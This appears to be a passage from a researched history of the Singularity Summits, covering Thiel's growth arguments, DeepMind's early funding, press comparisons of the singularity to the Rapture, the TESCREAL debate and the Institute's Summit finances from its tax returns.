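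Someone who earns $100,000 a year and owes $100,000 at 5% interest will owe about $163,000 after ten years if he repays nothing. If his income also grows by 5% a year, the debt will still equal one year's income. If it grows by only 1%, he will earn about $110,000, and the debt will equal almost a year and a half's income. An economy that has borrowed expecting fast growth can get into the same trouble.

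This account of 2008 is incomplete, though. Lenders had given mortgages to people who had little chance of repaying them unless house prices kept rising, and they could have done that in a fast-growing economy too. American productivity had grown quickly in the ten years before 2005. Thiel could answer that those years raised expectations too high. In an interview quoted by Econlib (2011), he said people had expected the country to be far wealthier in 2010 than in 1995. A reader of The New Atlantis disputed his other figures, arguing that benefits such as health insurance had raised workers' total pay and that average hours had fallen from 1,888 a year in 1973 to 1,792 in 2008.

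The New Atlantis's reporter asked Thiel what would happen when growth reached its limits. Thiel said there might be another collapse like the last one, and that people would have to deal with it then. The reporter later wished he had asked why anyone should hurry if a collapse was coming anyway. Thiel's argument justifies wanting enough growth to pay existing debts, but it doesn't show that the growth has to come from a singularity or that borrowing more against future growth would be wise.

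He also told the audience that there would be no more bubbles for 20 years, because people had become too aware of them and the economy would either boom continuously or remain in a bust. Two years earlier he had predicted a series of bubbles over the next ten or twenty years. The earlier forecast was more accurate, since Bitcoin alone has lost more than three-quarters of its value at least three times since 2009.

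Later that day Thiel joined Yudkowsky and the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey for a discussion. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel said that once he had found out about the singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Yudkowsky also talked about saving the world, but Thiel wanted to do it by making sure the singularity came soon enough.

### Where slow progress meets exponential growth

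In 2011 Thiel gave a talk on slowing progress, titled "Back to the Future". His statements elsewhere that year are a good guide to his views. McCullagh (2011), in *Peter Thiel thinks tech innovation has 'stalled'*, reported from Aspen in August that Thiel saw "insane progress" in computers and the Internet but thought that technology as a whole had "stalled out". In October Thiel published an essay in *National Review*, "The End of the Future". One of his examples was travel, which had become faster with sailing ships, railways, cars and aircraft until the airlines retired Concorde in 2003.

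Cowen gave his talk on stagnation at the same Summit, but his agreement with Thiel isn't independent evidence. Asked on Econlib whether Thiel had seen an advance copy of his book, Cowen replied in the comments that he had credited Thiel in the book.

Both were hard to reconcile with the views of Kurzweil, who also spoke at that Summit. If the overall pace of progress doubles every decade, as he claimed, it was about 12 times as fast in 2009 as in 1973, yet Thiel found no growth in wages between those years. Kurzweil could reply, as he had to Norvig, that his forecasts mainly concerned information technology, and Thiel agreed with him about that field. But Kurzweil had also promised big gains in life expectancy, which depend on progress in medicine. He expected medicine to become an information technology and speed up. Thiel, who guessed that he would live to between 100 and 120, complained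 to Reason that government interference was holding medicine back.

In the same interview, Thiel had said, like Kurzweil with his genome example, that exponential growth is slow at first and then fast. This may be true, but someone could use it to explain away any number of disappointing decades.

### Who would pay for AGI?

In 2007, Barney Pell, the founder of a search company called Powerset, explained why companies avoided AGI, according to *More on the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007). He said it was hard, nobody could say when it would work, and firms had good reason to prefer small improvements and "low-hanging fruit". A company with one product usually needs a program that does one thing well. Pell suggested that an AI that could do the kinds of jobs high school students get would be a sign of real progress, and he said AI researchers generally expected one within 100 years.

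He thought money might come from markets where general intelligence was essential to the product. The armed forces wanted robots that could cope when the rules of combat changed. Makers of video games and virtual worlds needed believable characters. Search engines would be far better if they understood language, and Powerset planned to build one that read every sentence on the Web. Thiel was one of Powerset's investors.

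Pell was right about language, the market that has since provided the most funding for general AI systems. His own company, Powerset, had less effect. Microsoft bought it in 2008 and used its technology in Bing, but Powerset relied heavily on rule-based software for analysing grammar, while the systems that eventually succeeded learned from huge amounts of text.

Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, said in his Summit talk that year that he expected people to create AI by evolution and then fail to understand it, according to *Singularity summit* (2007), a post on the blog Information Processing. He had set out the argument in Jurvetson (2006), *The Dichotomy of Design and Evolution*. He wrote that engineers can either design a complex system or evolve one by repeatedly varying programs and keeping the best. Designed systems are predictable and have reusable parts, but they break easily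 and had solved only simple problems. Evolved systems, in which he included trained neural networks, can be robust and adaptable, but their makers understand only the process that produced them and not how they work inside.

In the comments under his essay, Jurvetson told a story about researchers who evolved circuits on reprogrammable chips. One circuit outperformed the others but stopped working when they took it out of the room. It had been using neighbouring circuits through radio interference, which nobody had planned. A reader suggested making evolved systems easier to understand by forcing them to develop in separate parts with fixed connections. Jurvetson doubted that this would be powerful enough if a designer had to specify the parts in advance.

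His argument has held up well. Today's leading AI systems are trained neural networks, and researchers still understand only fragments of how they work. He also predicted that people would let the improvement continue without stopping to take each version apart. Companies now employ people to study the insides of their models, but they don't wait for a full explanation before building the next one. His argument was awkward for the Institute, which hoped for an AI whose goals its designers understood. Jurvetson asked in the essay whether an evolved AI could have "a bias toward friendliness", and said the answer was not yet clear.

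The 2009 venture capital panel, which followed Thiel's talk, showed how little the summit's ideas affected ordinary investing. Thiel sat with Mark Gorenberg and David S. Rose, and Bob Pisani of the television channel CNBC moderated. Pisani asked how the singularity influenced their decisions. According to The New Atlantis, one panellist answered that they were all optimistic about technology but that he didn't look more than ten years ahead. Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 20 years. Thiel thought it was a good time to invest in biotechnology. He also liked companies that expected to lose money for a long time, because other investors undervalued them. He said that the first five or six investors in FedEx had lost money before the seventh made a lot.

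An annoyed audience member asked why nobody had mentioned investing in AI. Thiel did not seem enthusiastic. Some audience members were keener, including two hedge fund managers from London who told Myers over lunch that the singularity was vital to their long-term investments.

### Hassabis, Thiel and the chess opening

Many people came to the Summits to meet each other. Khan wrote that he and the crowd who were always in the coffee room went mostly to socialise, and that he expected to get more from the people he met in bars than from the talks. About 100 people attended the 2007 Summit's launch party at Thiel's house in San Francisco's Marina District, where Bailey first met Thiel. The 2010 opening reception was around Marina Boulevard, in the same neighbourhood, according to a news story quoted in Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010*. The story doesn't name the host, but Thiel is the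 obvious candidate.

Hassabis and Legg both spoke in 2010, and Hassabis had wanted an invitation mainly to reach Thiel. According to Business Insider, which was retelling a *New York Times* report, Hassabis talked to Thiel at a party at Thiel's home about chess instead of DeepMind's business plan. He said that the best players understood the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. A bishop can cross the whole board in one move but stays on one colour, while a knight moves only a short distance but can reach every square. Thiel was impressed and met Hassabis, Legg and their co-founder Mustafa Suleyman the next day. He later invested about $2.25 million.

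Hassabis himself said that he had prepared for the meeting for a year and chose chess as his "unique hook" because he knew that Thiel loved it. Thiel had told Reason that he was a nationally ranked player as an undergraduate. The accounts of the next day's meeting and the sum come from reporters. Business Insider doesn't say that the party was part of the Summit, but Hassabis's year of preparation matches the year he spent trying to get invited, so the party very probably was.

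Some later accounts credit Yudkowsky with the introduction. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding, but gave no details. Legg already had a connection to the Institute, whose Canadian branch had awarded him a prize for his research in 2008.

Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's venture capital firm Founders Fund, championed the investment in DeepMind when most people thought AI was a dead end, according to Shortform's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with Mallaby. Thiel encouraged this kind of unpopular bet by giving his partners a lot of freedom. Mallaby wrote *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis, with Hassabis's cooperation. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of the biography, Thiel had decided by late 2012 against putting in more money because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer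 found the second reason "bizarre" for 2012, but it is less strange given that Thiel had invested partly because hardly anybody else would.

The Summit therefore helped DeepMind find its first important investor. Hassabis had planned the approach rather than leaving it to chance, and Nosek still had to argue for the investment.

### Tallinn came by another route

Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune as one of the engineers behind Skype, became concerned about AI risk through reading rather than through a Summit. He has said in interviews that Yudkowsky's essays persuaded him, and that he arranged to meet Yudkowsky in California in 2009. He already knew the Institute's work well when he spoke at the 2011 Summit on balancing the interests of the individual, society and the universe. He returned in 2012 with the talk on metaphysics and hard takeoff.

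Jaan Tallinn took no part in DeepMind's first funding round. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. People often name him with Peter Thiel as one of DeepMind's original backers. A commenter, apparently Tallinn, called this "moderately misleading" under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

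## How did the press portray the Summits?

Many people who wrote about the Summits compared the singularity to the Rapture. Many American evangelicals believe that in the Rapture, Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The usual name for the comparison, "the rapture of the nerds", is older than the Summits and became known through science fiction.

### The history of a joke

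The earliest commonly cited use of the phrase is in *The Cassini Division*, a 1998 novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* quotes it as "the Rapture for nerds" and attributes it to one of the characters. According to Glenn's (2020) plot summary in *Diamond Age 75 (53)*, a military force guards humanity against the Outwarders, godlike posthuman AIs whose goals nobody understands, and secretly plans to attack them first. Ellen Ngwethu, a member of this force who despises the Outwarders, makes the joke.

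The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* calls MacLeod's phrase "clearly dismissive and ironic". Ngwethu is certainly dismissive, but in the novel the nerds did get their Rapture, which is why she wants to destroy them. *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (Shalizi, 1999), an early review, already used the phrase as another name for the singularity. Shalizi couldn't decide whether Ngwethu was humanity's saviour, its worst mass murderer or both.

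People who hoped for the singularity made much the same joke. The Extropians were a 1990s community that discussed AI, uploading and very long lives. Max More, who published their journal, spoke at the first Summit. The Extropians jokingly called the coming changes "the technorapture", according to *On our way to the technorapture* (Williams, 1999), a book review in the business magazine *Red Herring*. American readers would have understood the reference. Williams cited a 1980s poll in which 39% of Americans agreed that nuclear war was inevitable and that the Rapture would follow.

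By February 2006, three months before the first Summit, "for nerds" had become "of the Nerds" in at least one place, a comment on the blog of the writer Benjamin Rosenbaum (2006). The commenter suggested that if the singularity is the Rapture of the Nerds, "then Nerd Hell is other people". Doctorow credited MacLeod with the phrase the next year, but MacLeod apparently didn't claim to have invented it. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), a discussion on the online forum The WELL, the novelist Charles Stross recalled MacLeod saying that he had picked it up elsewhere. Stross couldn't remember where, but promised to ask again.

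Doctorow and Stross used the phrase as the title of a comic novel, which Tor published in September 2012, less than six weeks before the last Summit. Its hero, Huw, dislikes technology and sits on a jury that decides which inventions to release into the world. Neither author was as hostile as the title suggests. Doctorow told the WELL forum that the book had "measured ambivalence, rather than raw contempt", and that parts of the singularity story excited him as much as they did anybody. Stross said that uploading to "AI heaven" would be kind of cool, and called himself a sceptic but not a hater.

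### How good is the comparison?

Some critics seriously compared transhumanism to religion. Smith (2010), a lawyer writing for the Center for Bioethics and Culture, argued that most transhumanists are materialists who still want eternal life, so they have invented a substitute that offers the benefits of faith "without the burden of sin". He called the singularity roughly equivalent to the Second Coming.

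The two beliefs do have a lot in common. Both promise a sudden transformation of the world and an escape from death. Both also attract people who set dates. Kurzweil chose 2045 for the singularity, and the Californian preacher Harold Camping chose 21 May 2011 for the Rapture. When that day passed quietly, Camping moved the end of the world to 21 October, five days after the 2011 Summit closed. (Many Christians reject date-setting, because the Gospels say that nobody knows the day or the hour.)

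A participant in the WELL discussion quoted a more specific charge by Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, that people who predict a utopia always expect it before they die. Armstrong tested this joke on his database of AI predictions and found no real evidence for it.

The first difference is whether people think the world is getting better or worse. Williams was reviewing a book by the journalist Alex Heard, who had travelled among Americans expecting the end of the world to write it. Many of them were hopeful because they thought things were getting worse, which meant that rescue was near. The life-extension enthusiasts puzzled Heard because they were hopeful for the opposite reason, that things were getting much better. Kurzweil, with his rising curves, belongs with the life-extension enthusiasts.

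Kurzweil, Good and Vinge also proposed a mechanism. People can measure the price of computing and show that a forecast was wrong, as with Kurzweil's prediction of a laptop matching the brain's capacity by 2022, but they can't do the same with divine intervention. Stross thought the mechanism had gaps. In *dude you broke the future* (2018), he said that the story of the AI singularity includes "... and then a miracle happens" at many points, and that its believers have "reinvented Christianity". He traced transhumanism back to the Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fyodorov, through Fyodorov's disciple Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the rocket equation.

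Stross's complaint about miracles is much more useful than the comparison to Christianity, because readers can use it to find gaps in the argument. One gap is the step from a computer as fast as a brain to a computer that thinks, which Armstrong had found that many forecasters skipped. Sounding Christian does not in itself make an argument weaker. The resemblance may also not be to Christianity in particular. Hughes, the bioethicist who spoke in 2007, traced the wish to overcome human limits and enter a new social order to the earliest recorded cultures. If people have always wanted this, they should be careful with any forecast that promises it, but the wish is not evidence that the forecast is false.

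The religious comparison is weakest for the Institute's own message. Christian accounts of the end times also warn of disaster, including war and plague, but believers expect to escape, and God has already decided how the story ends. Salamon said in a 2009 talk that an uncontrolled AI would kill everybody, including those who had seen it coming, and that whether this happened depended on what people did first. Vassar also described a future unlike heaven, telling Myers that people living after the singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world".

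### What the Institute answered

Yudkowsky had rejected one version of the charge in 2007, when he distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity from "apocalyptism", the vague expectation of something huge. He gave a more general answer in a later interview with Horgan, who introduced him as a smart person with a preposterous belief and compared him to Francis Collins, a leading geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Horgan had called the singularity an escapist fantasy, and he asked Yudkowsky why that was wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalysing people, and that this never works. He argued that people's hopes and fears about AI don't affect what will happen when an AI can do AI research.

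This is a good reply to anyone who treats the comparison as a refutation, but it describes the behaviour of the singularity's supporters less well. A Facebook group named after Kurzweil's date asked members to send messages about the singularity to friends or strangers at 20:45 on the first of every month. In *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, an enthusiast using the name Singularity Utopia (2011) protested that the singularity was the opposite of religion because it needed confidence in human powers instead of faith in supernatural ones. That answers the point about miracles, but people can also have far too much confidence in human powers. The Institute couldn't control such enthusiasts, but it put Kurzweil on stage every year.

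### 2006 and 2007: machines that outsmart their makers

The press release for the first Summit had "Superintelligence" in its headline, and the *San Francisco Chronicle* took up the same theme. Tom Abate's preview, "Smarter than thou?", appeared the day before the event. In the excerpt reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Abate began by asking what would happen to "mere mortals" if machines outsmarted them. Yudkowsky told him that the outcome could be extremely good if people handled it correctly, but "very, very bad" if they made a mistake. Abate also called the Summit a Bay Area "coming-out party" for transhumanism, a phrase that has been remembered better than the rest of the article.

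There was little other newspaper coverage. Two months later, Science and Reason's list of further reading had Abate's article, a friendly profile of Kurzweil from his hometown paper, and several blogs. In 2007, by contrast, Omohundro counted more than 40 media outlets.

Marcus Wohlsen's report for the Associated Press opened by comparing the point at which machines become smarter than their makers to a black hole, where the laws of physics stop making sense. Wohlsen soon turned to AI researchers at the Summit who wanted ethical guidelines while there was still time. NPR followed in December with a report by Rick Kleffel headlined "Artificial Intelligence Enters Brave New World".

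Bailey opened and closed his *Reason* report with AI risk. He objected to Hughes's idea of government control because governments can be "superhuman psychopaths" themselves, noting that they were responsible for most of the 262 million violent deaths of the twentieth century. He also doubted that anyone could permanently stop human psychopaths from building an AI in secret. He concluded that readers should "hope for and support" the Institute's attempt to build a friendly one first. No other major report on a Summit came so close to a fundraising appeal. The conclusion is natural for a libertarian magazine, but it leaves out the possibility that the Institute could fail or build something dangerous itself.

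An extract from the web magazine 10 Zen Monkeys' interview with Brooks, on the website of his laboratory, MIT CSAIL (2007), begins with "the world's geekiest geeks" gathering at the Palace of Fine Arts.

### 2008 and 2009: Kurzweil and his audience

*IEEE Spectrum* published its special report on the singularity four months before the 2008 Summit, so the report did not cover the event itself. An extract describes superintelligent machines producing smarter "progeny" within weeks or days, followed by explosive economic growth and a "technoindustrial rampage". Besides Horgan and Brooks, the editors invited two neuroscientists who study consciousness, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi. The physicist Richard Jones titled his contribution "Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture".

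Wendy Grossman covered the Summit for the *Guardian* and opened with the "hockey stick" in the curve that the audience was waiting for. She also wrote about Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, for the technology site The Inquirer, under the headline "Intel's Rattner says the machines will get us in the end". The headline is a little surprising, because no talk at the 2008 Summit had AI risk in its title. The columnist Sonia Arrison, who later spoke at a Summit, noted that Rattner and Modha both thought strong machine intelligence possible. She wrote that a computer able to save or threaten humanity was a long way off, but that it wouldn't hurt to start thinking about it.

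In July 2009, an AI researcher, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, brought up the Rapture again. He had called a meeting of computer scientists to discuss whether their field needed limits. "Technologists are replacing religion," he told the *New York Times*, adding that this was new in the past five to eight years. Strudelkugel quoted the passage on the discussion site Slashdot, in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*. The same article reported that the scientists were worried about losing control of AI systems, so Horvitz could see the enthusiasts as religious and still take the danger seriously enough to call a meeting.

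That October, *Calling all transhumanists*, a preview of the New York Summit, said the singularity is to futurists "what the Rapture is to fundamentalist Christians". It also claimed the 2008 Summit had drawn 1,000 people, twice as many as the organisers had allowed to register. The preview shares several phrases, including "tech soothsayers", with Myers's report in *Forbes* a week later, so she may have written both.

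In *Forbes*, Myers began with the idea of machine intelligence surpassing and merging with human intelligence, then turned to Kurzweil, the singularity's "main man", and his date of 2029. She mentioned "cargo-cult enthusiasm", a reference to the Pacific islanders who built imitation airstrips in the hope that planes would bring them goods. For a sceptical view, she turned to Ariel Rabkin, a third-year doctoral student at Berkeley who hadn't attended. Rabkin said that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity. This was useful evidence about computer scientists in 2009, but Berkeley had changed by 2016, when the AI researcher Stuart Russell opened a centre there to work on keeping advanced AI under human control.

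*Popular Science* paid more attention to arguments, such as Chalmers's case for evolving an AI inside a simulation. *The New Atlantis* also covered the arguments, but its most memorable details are about the audience. When Kurzweil came on, a few people tried to start a standing ovation and nobody joined in. The reporter compared Kurzweil to a king who comes down after the play to give his judgement, and wrote that everyone was rapt, "but not because they especially want to know what he has to say". *Forbes* described the same entrance as a triumph. Both accounts report loud applause, but the failed ovation suggests that the audience's devotion to Kurzweil had limits.

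### 2010 and 2011: immortality

The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* began at the opening reception of the 2010 Summit and asked whether futurists were leading everyone to "nerdocalypse". Its introduction promised robots, immortality, Stevie Wonder (a friend and customer of Kurzweil's) and "fruit-fly porn". But it also called the Summit the world's leading forum for serious discussion of such things.

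The best-known coverage was Lev Grossman's cover story for *TIME*, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", which drew on the August 2010 Summit. The Institute's page on the Summits dates the story to 2010, but the issue is dated 21 February 2011. The article opens with the 17-year-old Kurzweil on a television game show in 1965, playing piano music that a computer had composed, and doesn't discuss AI risk until much later.

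*TIME*'s headline combined two of Kurzweil's forecasts. He had predicted the singularity for 2045, but his forecast about death, made at Stanford in 2006, was for about 2021. The magazine moved immortality to the later date and made it the main story.

A month earlier, NPR had broadcast a report by Martin Kaste called "The Singularity: Humanity's Last Invention?", a title that alludes to Good's remark about the ultraintelligent machine. The report covered the Institute and its ideas rather than a Summit. At least in the headlines, reporters who started from the Institute focused on danger, while those who started from Kurzweil focused on living forever.

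The table sorts the main reports by headline and opening.

| Year | Report | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | *San Francisco Chronicle* | AI risk |
| 2007 | Associated Press | Machines smarter than people, with AI risk soon after |
| 2007 | NPR | The future of AI |
| 2007 | Bailey, *Reason* | AI risk |
| 2007 | 10 Zen Monkeys | The audience's oddity |
| 2008 | *IEEE Spectrum* (on the idea, before the Summit) | The intelligence explosion |
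| 2008 | *Guardian* | The audience's hopes |
| 2008 | The Inquirer | AI risk, half as a joke |
| 2009 | Myers, *Forbes* | Kurzweil's forecasts |
| 2009 | *Popular Science* | Speakers' arguments about AI |
| 2009 | The New Atlantis, on the first evening | Kurzweil and his audience |
| 2010 | The Independent | The audience's oddity and immortality |
| 2011 | *TIME* | Kurzweil and life extension |

Three of the first eight reports led with AI risk, and none of the last five did. The sample is small, and a different choice of articles could change the count. But the shift matches the programme, which moved away from AI risk after 2007. It was reasonable for reporters to lead with immortality at a conference that had five talks on biology and one on AI risk.

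### The religious reading returns

In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism looks forward to humans merging with technology and spreading through space, while longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future. Torres and Gebru argued that these overlapping beliefs drive the race to build AGI. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, compared the movement to a religion in his 2024 book *Tech Agnostic*, and he considers it more influential than most of the world's religions.

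Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) took up the argument after somebody threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had said in a podcast that Yudkowsky influenced him. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky condemned the attack and said that "only law can prevent extinction". The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop quickly, blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" and added a photograph of Charles Manson. Hughes had discussed years earlier how movements of this kind, and the Christian groups that feared them, might inspire violence. The risk of violence is real, but Andreessen's label groups the many people who oppose violence with the few who don't, and it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

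Torres thinks Andreessen and Yudkowsky belong to the same faith and that their dispute is a "clash of eschatologies" within it. Torres compares the singularity to the Rapture, an AI catastrophe to the final judgement, and the revival of the frozen dead to resurrection. Torres left evangelical Christianity, adopted transhumanism to fill "a religion-shaped hole", and then left that too. This experience makes Torres a well-informed witness, though perhaps one inclined to see the second belief as a copy of the first.

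Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, answered that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores the many parts of AI's history that don't fit. The Summits partly support his objection, since Thrun spoke about a self-driving car and Ferrucci about a quiz-playing computer, and neither project depended on a theory of salvation. Torres replied that whether something is polemical is in the eye of the beholder and that there is good reason to be upset, which defends the argument's tone but doesn't address the omissions.

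Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects to being grouped with Andreessen. According to Brennan, Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the Internet did, while many people who work on AI safety think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. Grouping them together obscures this disagreement. But Brennan concedes that the two sides have similar views in many ways, and remarks that what Lutherans hate most is "a different kind of Lutheran". Torres is therefore probably right about the two sides' shared origins, which are visible in the Summits' speaker lists.

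Torres, a self-described "ardent apostate", also believes that trying to build the promised utopia will end in human extinction, and that even the best outcome of the race to AGI is one where people are pushed aside and eliminated. Yudkowsky has been warning of extinction from AI for about 20 years. If his warning is only a matter of faith, it is hard to explain why an apostate still shares it.

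## What did the Summits cost and earn?

The first two Summits lost money. By 2010 the conference was roughly covering its costs, excluding staff time. The evidence comes mainly from the Institute's Form 990s, the public annual returns that most American charities file with the IRS. These cover the whole charity, so the Summit's figures have to be separated from the rest.

MIRI, the Institute's successor, has posted every tax return since 2000 on its page *Transparency and Financials*. The accountants' reports on the same page begin with 2012, the year of the last Summit. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organisation's database of charities, gives the main figures from each return from 2010 onwards. *SIAI* (2011), an analysis by Brandon Reinhart, is the best guide to the earlier years. Reinhart was a LessWrong reader who had no connection with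 the Institute and had never given it money.

In the table, Summit income from 2010 onwards is the Institute's programme income, meaning income from its activities rather than gifts. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Year | Summit cost | Summit income | Institute's total income | Institute's total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | About $110,000 | No ticket sales; sponsorship unknown | — | — |
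| 2007 | $101,577 | About $50,000 from tickets | —; three gifts alone came to $323,000 | —; less than income |
| 2008 | — | — | —; less than spending | — |
| 2009 | — | — | $631,794 | About $513,000 (estimate), plus a theft of $118,803 |
| 2010 | Slightly less than income, according to the Institute | $158,891 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | — | $282,134 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | — | $295,086 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |

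Programme income is a good but imperfect estimate of Summit income. Reinhart wrote that all of it came from the Summit, and it fell to $1,203 in 2013, after the sale. But the Center for Applied Rationality also left the Institute in 2012, so some of the programme income in 2011 and 2012 could have come from fees for rationality training. The 2012 total includes another $332,324 from selling assets, probably the Summit itself.

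Multiplying attendance by the ticket price gives a much higher income than the returns do. At $498 each, the 800 people Forbes counted in 2009 would have brought in almost $400,000, nearly two-thirds of the Institute's total income that year. In 2010 the cheapest standard ticket was $485, but programme income was only about $265 per person, based on a blogger's estimate of 600 attendees. If 2010 was the largest Summit so far, as Reinhart had heard, the average was below $200. Discounts and free places for speakers and reporters presumably explain much of the gap.

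### From free seats to a small surplus

Sponsors helped pay for the Stanford Summit in 2006, and Emerson sold $50 tickets in 2007. Reinhart was therefore wrong to write that the Institute first charged for registration and accepted sponsors in 2008. The ticket sales explain why he found Summit income in the 2007 return. He cited Yudkowsky's 2008 post and seems to have taken its joke about "actual money" literally.

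That Summit cost $110,000, according to a commenter under the post *Singularity Summit 2008*. The Institute and the sponsors paid all of it. The same commenter thought the 2007 Summit had "undoubtedly cost more", as one would expect of a two-day event with lunch, but Reinhart found a reported cost of only $101,577. Either the $110,000 figure is too high or the $101,577 figure leaves something out. If the reported cost and the commenter's figure of $50,000 in ticket sales are right, the 2007 Summit lost about $52,000, or roughly $52 per $50 ticket.

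Emerson had set the price low to attract a large audience. A year later Yudkowsky explained that the Summits had been "media successes" but not "fundraising successes", so the organisers were trying something different. They also found donors, including Thiel, who promised two dollars for every dollar spent on registration, so a $100 ticket was worth $300 to the Institute. The cost of the 2008 Summit is unknown, and the Institute filed the short version of the form that year.

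By 2009 the conference was close to covering its costs. Reinhart, who had expected it to lose money, called it "nearly breaking even" in *SIAI Fundraising*, a first draft he posted in April 2011. In the finished version he said that the 2010 Summit had produced a surplus, a "significant achievement" because it could help to fund other work.

Reinhart did not yet have the 2010 return, so he probably learned of the surplus from the people at the Institute he had been talking to. They had already told GiveWell, a charity evaluator, much the same thing. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's fellowship programme, and some of his colleagues in February 2011. Karnofsky's notes record them as saying that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive". The two reports therefore probably count as one piece of evidence. It is believable, since an Institute trying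 to impress a charity evaluator would hardly have chosen the word "slightly".

The people Karnofsky interviewed also put the Institute's total expenses at around $500,000 a year, but the 2010 return lists $644,669. According to the notes, they were giving rough estimates, but a better explanation may be that they left out the Summit because it paid for itself. The Summit earned $158,891, and if it cost nearly that much, the Institute's other expenses were about $486,000, which is close to the figure they gave.

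### What the surplus leaves out

The people who ran the Summit could have been doing other work, so Reinhart was too generous in arguing that any donor or researcher it attracted was "effectively free" because it covered its costs. Amy Willey, who organised the last three Summits, was also the Institute's chief operating officer and earned about $50,000 a year. Vassar earned $60,000. If she spent half her time on the Summit in 2010 and he spent a quarter of his, their work would have cost $40,000, which is a quarter of that year's programme income and probably much more than the surplus. It is unclear whether the Institute had already counted some of their pay as a Summit cost.

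The layout of the form makes this hard to check. A charity reports its spending by type, such as salaries, travel and contracts, then separately describes its main programmes and gives the cost of each. The programme costs are already included in the spending by type. The $101,577 for 2007 was spread over several of those lines, so adding it to them would count it twice.

Reinhart made a mistake of this kind himself. In the 2009 return, the Institute listed the Summit, the fellowship programme and Yudkowsky's blog posts on rationality as its three accomplishments, and put $83,934 beside the blog posts. Elsewhere it reported Yudkowsky's pay as $95,550. Reinhart mistook the $83,934 for a bonus, and one reader called it the worst thing he had ever learned about the Institute. Yudkowsky replied that he had received only his normal salary. The Institute had reported the same money twice, and the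 Summit's cost could likewise include salaries.

The Institute may not have known the full cost either. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser wrote that one improvement in 2012 was that the staff had begun tracking the costs and expected benefits of all major projects. By then they had held six Summits. Financial controls had also been weak in other ways. In 2009 a contractor stole $118,803, more than the reported cost of the entire 2007 Summit. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Willey discovered the theft two months into an internship.

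Other omissions make the Summit's finances look worse than they were. Charities can often report a sponsor's payment as a gift if the sponsor gets only thanks in return, so some of the Summit's income may be listed under donations. The money donors promised for each registration in 2008 was also a gift, but the Summit shouldn't be credited with all of it, because Thiel was already a regular donor and might have given the same amount without registrations to match.

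The largest omission may be later donations from people who became interested in the Institute's work through a Summit. MIRI's list of its biggest donors starts at $500,000, well above the programme income of any Summit year. A single donor of that size gained through a Summit would outweigh all the surpluses combined.

### Can anyone trace a gift to a Summit?

Three people gave most of the Institute's donations in 2007:

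| Donor | Gift in 2007 |
|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | $125,000 |
| Robert F. Zahra Jr | $123,000 |
| Brian Cartmell | $75,000 |
| Total | $323,000 |

Together they gave more than six times what the Institute earned from ticket sales that year. Because of their donations, the Institute finished 2007 with a surplus despite losing $52,000 on a conference, and it spent some of that surplus in 2008.

None of the three gifts can be traced to a Summit. Reinhart gives only the year, so all of them could have arrived before the Summit in September. Thiel was certainly a supporter before the first Summit, which he helped to create. He led a fundraising drive that matched donations up to $100,000 and ended in February 2006. He joined the Institute's board of advisers that month, three months before the event at Stanford.

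Cartmell also supported the conference itself through his company, which was a partner of the 2008 Summit. The commenter who described the matching offer initially named him as one of its donors, but somebody corrected this. He could have encountered the Institute at the 2006 Summit and decided to help, or he could have backed the Summit because he already supported the Institute. There is even less evidence about Zahra.

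Tallinn, who came to the Institute through Yudkowsky's essays, is a clearer case. He and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000 of donations between December 2010 and January 2011, about nine months before Tallinn first spoke at a Summit. MIRI now lists both men and Thiel's foundation among the donors who have given at least half a million dollars.

A donor's account of where he first heard of the Institute would be good evidence, but no such account seems to exist for the Summit. There is evidence of this kind for *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010. According to the *Timeline*, later surveys found that at least four major donors in 2013 had first come across the Institute through it. In Karnofsky's notes, the staff said that the fellowship programme had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations",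 but they made no such claim for the Summit.

Such gifts could have gone unnoticed, because the Institute had no comprehensive database of donors until 2012. To list everyone who had given $1,000 or more, a staff member, apparently the media director Michael Anissimov, had to go through thousands of PayPal records and pick out the Summit payments by eye. Somebody who bought a ticket in 2009 and gave $5,000 in 2011 would have been easy to miss. Given the size of the audiences, there were probably several such people, but Yudkowsky's remark about fundraising suggests that there weren't many in the first two years.

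### Did the Summit double the budget?

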